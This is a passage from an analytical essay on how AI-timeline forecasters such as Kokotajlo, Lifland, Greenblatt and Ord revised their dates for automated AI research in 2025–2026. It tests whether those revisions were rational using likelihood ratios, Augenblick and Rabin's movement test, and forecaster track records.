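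Superforecasters gave a conditional median of 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. Over the previous nine months, they had also revised their rating of AI's technological impact by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for experts. Todd's ranking covers forecasts made mostly in 2025, and by spring 2026 the superforecasters were no longer the slower group on these questions.

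Superforecasters were also closer on AI's ability to forecast. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. By July 2026 the institute was reporting, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that the best systems had probably caught up, which is slightly short of beating the score. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human score dates from 2024 and that the comparison becomes less reliable every month. This is a reasonable objection to saying that AI matches superforecasters today, but it doesn't make anyone's forecast more accurate, because the question was about that same 2024 score.

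### Metaculus, Sentinel and individual reversals

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from many users, has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one asks for a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reading;
- reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section after training on fewer than ten SAT exams;
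- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

The harder question requires a system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, score at least 75% on every MMLU subject and 90% on average, and solve 90% of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. The system must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 from instructions, given suitable robot hardware.

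Todd reported in March 2025 that the median forecast for Metaculus's harder question was about 50 years away in 2020 and had moved to 2031 by December 2024. Neither Metaculus question measures progress toward automated research. An AI could run a research laboratory but fail the harder question because it could not assemble a model car, or fail the easier one because its training data contained too many old exams. A change in the Metaculus date may therefore reflect new expectations about robotics.

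Sentinel, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) connects the earlier dates to AI speeding up research and possibly creating a runaway loop. The article appeared two weeks after METR's assessment. If Sentinel was responding to that assessment, its revision does not independently support the AI Futures Project's revision.

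Some individuals have revised their views further. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents would take another decade to work, and two months later he said he had never felt so far behind in his profession. Patel, whose 2025 interviews drew attention to the case for slow progress, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months. These statements show where opinion is heading, but several of these people have read the same report and talked to each other, so their views are not fully independent.

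### What a good record shows about automated research

How much these results show about whom to trust depends on how closely the questions are related. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave the four AI outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. But all four happened largely because language models improved faster than people expected. If they count as a single surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1.

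Todd's comparisons have the same weakness, and they all come from one period of rapid growth. Someone who always predicts fast progress would have scored well in that period, whatever their reasons. Forecasters who expected slower progress were also right on some questions. Most people expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it has not had one, so a forecaster can badly misjudge benchmark progress and still be right about its effects.

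Research inside AI companies may be more like the economy than like a benchmark. Naam calculates that the time horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google report for their own work, and that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. The scenario still has one of the best records on Todd's list, because it was close on several other measures and underestimated revenue.

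In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 resolved short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. Existential risk is a different subject from the date of automated research, and 38 questions is a small sample. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who forecast benchmarks accurately will be accurate about everything else. This applies equally to low estimates of risk. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) cites experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and a good record on questions about green hydrogen gives that estimate little support. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) raises the same problem for AI forecasters, which now match the best people on ordinary questions but may do worse on unusual ones.

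Forecasts of research speed are a better test, but there are few of them. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. The experts gave a 20.5% chance that progress would become three times as fast if AI could do month-long research, and the superforecasters gave 18%. Experts and superforecasters had differed widely on benchmarks in 2022, but they nearly agreed here. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because the best models can only do tasks of about a week in METR's tests.

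The AI Futures Project made a forecast that METR's November study could test. Even Kokotajlo, who had one of the best records on benchmarks and revenue, had thought a speedup as large as the study found very unlikely, so he underestimated the quantity that matters most for automated research. The automated researcher itself has not arrived, so no forecaster has a record on predicting it. Lifland and colleagues now expect it in 2027.

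## What the revisions have in common and how to judge them

Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland all moved their forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The table lists their main revisions, plus one change in the AI Futures Project's model that readers could easily mistake for a change of mind.

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Before | After | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
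| Aug 2025 | Greenblatt | Full automation by the end of 2028 | 25% | 15% | No very large jump in 2025 |
| Apr 2025 to Jan 2026 | Kokotajlo | AGI, median | 2028 | December 2030 | Greenblatt's arguments, new model |
| Apr 2025 to Jan 2026 | Lifland | AGI, median | 2031 | January 2035 | Errors in the old model, new model |
| Dec 2025 | The project's model | Superhuman Coder (SC) | January 2027 | December 2031 | Corrected equations, new settings |
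| Apr 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder (AC), median | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | METR's time horizons, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Apr 2026 | Lifland | AC, median | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | METR's time horizons |
| Apr 2026 | Greenblatt | Full automation by the end of 2028 | 15% | 26–29% | Large software projects that AI can check |
| Aug 2026 | Kokotajlo | AC, median | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | Coding uplift, revenue |
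| Aug 2026 | Lifland | AC, median | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | Coding uplift, revenue |
| Nov 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Even odds by the end of 2028 | Probably in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |
| Nov 2026 | Lifland | SAR | Median no earlier than January 2030 | Probably in 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

The revisions in these rows are less independent than they seem. METR's work prompted most of them, and the forecasters influence each other, as when Greenblatt helped persuade Kokotajlo in August 2025. One forum commenter with similar timelines tries to limit this by publishing probabilities close to what they would believe without deferring to anyone. Otherwise, forecasters may defer to opinions that were themselves borrowed.

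### Changes in the question

The largest change in the table, almost five years, is in the project's model. Its authors' own AGI medians moved much less.

Forecasters can also appear to have changed their minds when they give a probability for a different milestone. The 30% in Greenblatt's April 2026 post for Redwood Research is for parity, the easier milestone, so it isn't directly comparable with his earlier 15%, which was for a different one. The post gives full automation "a bit below 30%" in the text and perhaps 26% in a footnote, so the table shows a range.

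In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the condition attached to its forecasts, which now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives the AC a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2029 if nobody slows AI down and 20% if somebody does, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 25%. The forecast for the actual world is 50% (0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%). Switching to the no-slowdown figure would raise the published probability to 60% and move the median earlier, even though the forecaster's views hadn't changed.

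This probably contributed little to the project's August revision, since the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the whole revision as slight.

The condition matters more now that Anthropic has begun to delay its own training runs. Any such delay breaks the August condition. The November forecast assumes only that there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown", so Lifland and colleagues will have to decide what counts as substantial if 2027 ends without an SAR after several short pauses. They could avoid that dispute by specifying now how long a slowdown must last to count, or by also publishing an unconditional forecast. Greenblatt's April dates rest on a third condition, because they account for ordinary regulation but mostly leave out aggressive government action. He thought this omission might be a mistake.

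### Why a forecaster should not see the next revision coming

A forecaster who gives an event 30% today but expects to give it 40% next month should move to 40% now. More exactly, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A likely small move one way can balance an unlikely large move the other way, so the common shorthand that nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision isn't quite right.

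Suppose a milestone has a constant 10% chance of arriving in each year. The chance that it arrives within five years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. If the first year passes without it, the chance for the same deadline falls to 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The forecaster can be 90% sure of having to revise downward, but there is also a 10% chance that the milestone arrives and the probability goes to 100%:

$$0.1\times100\%+0.9\times34.4\%\approx41\%$$

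No such rule applies to a median. In this example the median is the time *t* at which 0.9^*t* equals one half:

$$t=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.9}\approx6.6\text{ years}$$

After an uneventful year the median is still 6.6 years ahead, so the date has slipped by a year. If the milestone takes ten years to arrive, the forecaster will have correctly announced about ten one-year delays. Critics are therefore wrong to treat every slip as an admission of error. Because the date moves later when nothing happens, Kokotajlo's 2026 revisions to earlier dates are larger than the dates suggest. His AC median was almost four years away in December 2025 and fifteen months away in August 2026.

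Kokotajlo seems to have broken the rule in January 2026, when he said he expected private information to move his forecast earlier. If he expected this on average, he should already have moved his forecast most of the way. He might instead have thought that a small shift to an earlier date was likely and a large shift to a later date was possible, but he didn't say so.

### How strong the evidence had to be

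To see how much evidence a revision implies, it helps to convert probabilities into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*). By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the event will happen, divided by how probable it is if the event won't. For Greenblatt's two revisions the ratios are:

$$\frac{0.15/0.85}{0.25/0.75}\approx0.53,\qquad \frac{0.29/0.71}{0.15/0.85}\approx2.3$$

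Using his more precise figure of 26% instead of 29% lowers the second ratio to 2.0. The passing of time explains little of the first ratio, because he can't have thought full automation was at all likely to happen by August 2025.

A ratio of 0.53 means that what Greenblatt saw in 2025 was about half as likely in worlds where full automation comes by the end of 2028 as in other worlds. This would be true if, for example, half of the early-automation worlds had shown a very large jump by August 2025 and only 5% of the others had. The probability of seeing no jump would then be 50% in the first group and 95% in the second, and 50/95 is 0.53. Greenblatt thought before 2025 that a jump was plausible, but it is a strong claim that half of the paths to automation by the end of 2028 had to include a jump by August 2025. AI progress was also somewhat faster than its historical rate. The drop from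 25% to 15% looks a little large for that evidence alone. He had also suspected that he was still working from old beliefs, so part of the drop may correct an earlier estimate that was too high.

The rise in April 2026 is easier to justify. If the winter's results had a 20% chance in worlds without early automation, they needed only a 46% chance in worlds with it to justify the rise, which is a likelihood ratio of 2.3. Greenblatt had been surprised by two rounds of models in a row. He gave four main reasons for expecting automation sooner, and four independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 1.23 each would multiply to 2.3. His reasons overlap, so each needs a somewhat higher ratio, but still a modest one.

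Taken together, the two revisions multiply to about 1.2, or 1.05 with the 26%. Fifteen months of evidence left him almost where he started.

Lifland's November revision required much stronger evidence. He had given the AC, an easier milestone, a 10% chance by June 2027, so 15% is a generous guess at what he gave an SAR by the end of that year. He now thinks an SAR in 2027 is more likely than not, and moving from 15% to even odds takes a likelihood ratio of 5.7. METR's finding could be that strong if it is accurate. Suppose half of the worlds with an SAR in 2027 would show such a speedup by November 2026, compared with 5% of the others, which gives a ratio of 10. If METR had even a 10% chance of reporting the speedup when it wasn't there, the chances of such a report become 55% and 14.5%, and the ratio falls to 3.8. These percentages are invented, but they show that the size of the revision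 depends on how unlikely a false alarm was, which outsiders find hard to judge because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence.

### Measuring excess movement

Critics may lack the knowledge to judge each piece of evidence. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a test that uses only the forecaster's stated probabilities. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50%. For a rational forecaster, movement must on average equal the reduction in uncertainty, whatever the evidence.

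Their example is the probability that two fair coins both land heads, which starts at 25%. If the first coin lands heads and the second tails, the probability goes from 25% to 50% to 0%, and movement is 0.25² + 0.5², or 5/16. Movement is also 5/16 if both land heads, and it is 1/16 if the first lands tails. The average over the four equally likely outcomes is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75. Over many questions, a forecaster who repeatedly makes large revisions without becoming more certain will have more movement, on average, than initial uncertainty.

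For Greenblatt's series of 25%, 15% and 29%:

$$\text{movement}=0.10^2+0.14^2\approx0.030,\qquad \text{uncertainty reduction}=0.1875-0.2059\approx-0.018$$

He changed his forecast and ended up less certain than he began, so his excess movement is 0.048 (or 0.027 if the series ends at 26%). A positive value suggests overreaction, but a rational forecaster could easily produce the same series. Someone at 15% who has a one-in-three chance of rising to 29% and a two-in-three chance of falling to 8% is following the averaging rule exactly. If the evidence happens to favor early automation and the forecast rises to 29%, this forecaster shows excess movement too.

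A single series like Greenblatt's falls far short of showing irrational updating under Augenblick and Rabin's bounds. For a question that starts at 25% and eventually resolves, we can reject rational updating with 95% confidence only if total movement exceeds about 2.35. Greenblatt would have to swing between 15% and 29% almost 120 more times to reach that. The bound is deliberately cautious, but he would fall far below even a much tighter one. For their main test, which pools many series, Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3. That would take about a hundred series like Greenblatt's, from forecasters who didn't all react to the same METR results.

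Greenblatt admits that his guesses are unstable, which also adds movement. If each probability he states contains a random error of five percentage points, the errors add 0.005 to the expected movement of each revision, or about a third of his total. Augenblick and Rabin suggest treating large errors like these as a fault to detect, since a forecaster who gives different answers to the same evidence isn't updating rationally.

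The test doesn't work on dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values could be likely for some rational forecaster, because expected values, unlike probabilities, aren't confined to a fixed range. Medians don't even follow the averaging rule. Most of the revisions in the table therefore can't be tested as published. A reader of the *Q1 2026 timelines update* asked the AI Futures Project to chart how its whole probability distributions had changed over time, as well as its medians. The test requires those distributions.

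### Whether forecasters swing with each release

Wiblin offers the best support for the claim that forecasters overreact. He says moods about AI have swung up and down since 2021, somewhat independently of the technology. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) became two to three times as fast with the first reasoning models in September 2024 and then held that pace. GPT-5 was on trend, but the public saw it as a flop. Timelines lengthened in 2025 and shortened in 2026, while the ECI kept rising at roughly the same rate. Wiblin's video on why experts expected AGI later was out of date by the time he published it.

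Forecasters can still have reason to revise their forecasts when the index rises steadily, because they were also unsure what a given score would mean in practice. With Claude Opus 4.5, programmers began to find it faster to delegate a well-specified task than to do it themselves. Forecasters learned something new about how useful AI was at that score, even if the score itself was unsurprising.

Forecasters who try not to overreact can end up underreacting. In July, Wiblin interpreted the jump at Claude Mythos Preview as a one-time gain from an unusually large model, because progress over the next two months seemed to return to its old rate. He warned that two data points were too few to be sure, and shortened his own timelines by about a year. But METR's November study, which included newer internal models, found a lasting acceleration.

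Experiments suggest that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people single clues of 16 different strengths about which of two possibilities was true. People treated the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at clues that were right 64% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

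Greenblatt's revisions correspond to ratios of about 1.9 (the inverse of 0.53) and 2.0 to 2.3. At ratios of that size, people in the experiment were roughly right or slightly too cautious. The risk of overreacting is greater for someone who revises after every release. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted, people treat a clue with a ratio of 1.1 as if it were 1.16. Ten such clues in the same direction should multiply the odds by 2.6, but someone who made this mistake each time would multiply them by 4.4. Saving up evidence for a quarterly update may help, though people in the experiment who saw several clues also gave too little weight to their number.

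Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in sports betting and stock options. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close. If AI forecasters behave the same way, they were more likely to overreact than underreact in 2025, and the reverse is true now that they expect an SAR within about a year. Ordinary forecasters overreact too. In data on nearly 300 geopolitical questions, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction, and people who moved their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others.

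Someone who overreacts to each release should often have to reverse course. Augenblick and Rabin note that the best way to detect a mistake that is corrected in the next period is to check whether successive changes go in opposite directions. Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later three times between April 2025 and January 2026, then earlier three times, so they reversed direction only once. If each direction were a coin toss, six moves would have at most one reversal about 19% of the time. This pattern is the opposite of the one critics describe, but six moves are far too few to show that he underreacts, and the drift of medians explains some of the later dates.

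Greenblatt's one reversal fits their charge better. He conceded at Redwood Research, in reply to the reader who thought he had overreacted to GPT-5, that a title about 2025 as a whole might have been more accurate. After seven weeks, Cotra judged her forecast for December 2026 much too conservative, mainly because of one model whose time horizon METR could place only between 5.3 and 66 hours. If horizons doubled every four months, even the bottom of that range would grow to about 30 hours in ten months, above her median forecast of 24 hours. If they doubled every seven months, it would reach only 14 hours. Her revision made sense only if the faster trend was real, which one release could not establish, but METR's November result supports her.

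Forecasters can best answer this charge by saying in advance what would change their minds. In April 2026, an AI Futures Project author confirmed to a reader that the project's timelines were fairly sensitive to how impressive new models were, and much less to the opinions of AI company staff. The author added that a solid trend in coding uplift would be significantly better evidence than METR's time horizons. The November 2026 revision responded to evidence close to the kind the author had named.

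### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

In an essay from early 2026, Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford, argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of trying to decide whether short or long timelines are right. Informed people disagree greatly, so anyone who gives a narrow range is treating it as very unlikely that someone equally well informed sees the matter more clearly. The experts' own ranges are also wide. Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's forecast at the time gave AI that matches top experts a 28% chance of arriving in the current American presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later still. Ord's own median for transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could take over the world or that doubles the rate of technological progress, was 2038, and his 80% range was three to a hundred years away.

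Ord concludes that governments should prepare for transformative AI to arrive early, because only crude responses will be left by the time the uncertainty is gone. He also thinks people should keep some slow projects going. He allows five years for a book to have an effect and gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving sooner, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

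One commenter accepted the broad range but thought most people should still plan for short timelines, because fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, early arrival is more dangerous, and work that prepares for it tends to remain useful if AI takes longer. This is compatible with Ord's argument, since a plan should weigh how much a person can achieve in each case as well as how likely it is. Other commenters objected that the events in Ord's definition could happen years apart. Ord replied that exact definitions lead to arguments about irrelevant details, such as the last 1% of remote jobs. He has a point, but without an exact definition, part of his wide range comes from uncertainty about what "transformative" means.

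Ord's argument also helps explain why medians swing. Suppose evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises the chance of arrival by the old median date from 50% to 54.5%. The median moves by about eleven months if the forecaster gives each year around that date a 5% chance, but by less than three months if each year has a 20% chance. People with broad distributions should therefore expect modest evidence to move their medians a lot, and a one-year shift doesn't prove that they were overconfident before or are overreacting now.

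A forecaster with a broad distribution should still revise it when new evidence arrives. Someone who gave an event a 20% probability and then received evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 5.7 should raise that probability to 59%. Ord wrote before METR studied Anthropic, and the disagreement he relied on has since narrowed but not disappeared.

### What each way of updating can miss

Kokotajlo and Lifland re-estimated a trend when they shortened METR's doubling time in April 2026. The main advantage of this kind of revision is that readers can repeat it with the same data. But a trend in one ability is weak evidence about the other abilities a milestone requires. AI could keep doubling its time horizon on checkable tasks while its research taste hardly improved. Forecasters also need results from several more models to tell a lasting speedup from a temporary one, and by then the forecast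 may be badly out of date.

Kokotajlo also changed a threshold when he cut the time horizon he thought an AC needs. This can correct a requirement that was too strict, but his reason was Opus 4.6, which had already steepened the trend, so he may have counted the same model twice. Greenblatt warns of a related mistake in his April post. His timelines already assumed that progress would speed up as AI became more useful to researchers, so he could not treat that speedup as a separate reason to shorten them. Thresholds are hard to argue about. One of Kokotajlo's co-authors wrote in a comment for the AI Futures Project that he didn't fully understand part of Kokotajlo's reasoning. Kokotajlo thinks an AC may only need to handle tasks of a certain length, after which it improves faster than its tasks get longer.

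Comparing a scenario with events uses many kinds of evidence, including revenue and computing power, so it depends less on any one benchmark. But it can't detect errors in stages that haven't been reached yet, so when the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it couldn't test the scenario's account of automated research.

Keeping only the model runs that match a surprising observation, as Lifland and colleagues did in November, forces a forecaster to work out what the observation implies for the rest of the model. But it doesn't catch errors in the equations, because every remaining run has the same errors. This problem is worst when the surprise is large. Filtering 1,000 of Kokotajlo's runs would have left fewer than 40, all of them unusual for that model.

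Judgment is the only one of these methods that can account for factors nobody has modeled, but it is also the hardest for others to check. The same co-author guessed that, outside the model's settings, his AC forecast differed from Kokotajlo's mostly because of "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was heading. It is also hard to tell whether judgment has improved a forecast, as Lifland's adjustments show. In August 2026 he was still glad that he had moved his first SC median from the model's December 2028 to 2030. Three months later he expected SAR, which is more advanced than SC, in 2027. If he is right this time, the model's date was already too late and his adjustment made the forecast less accurate.
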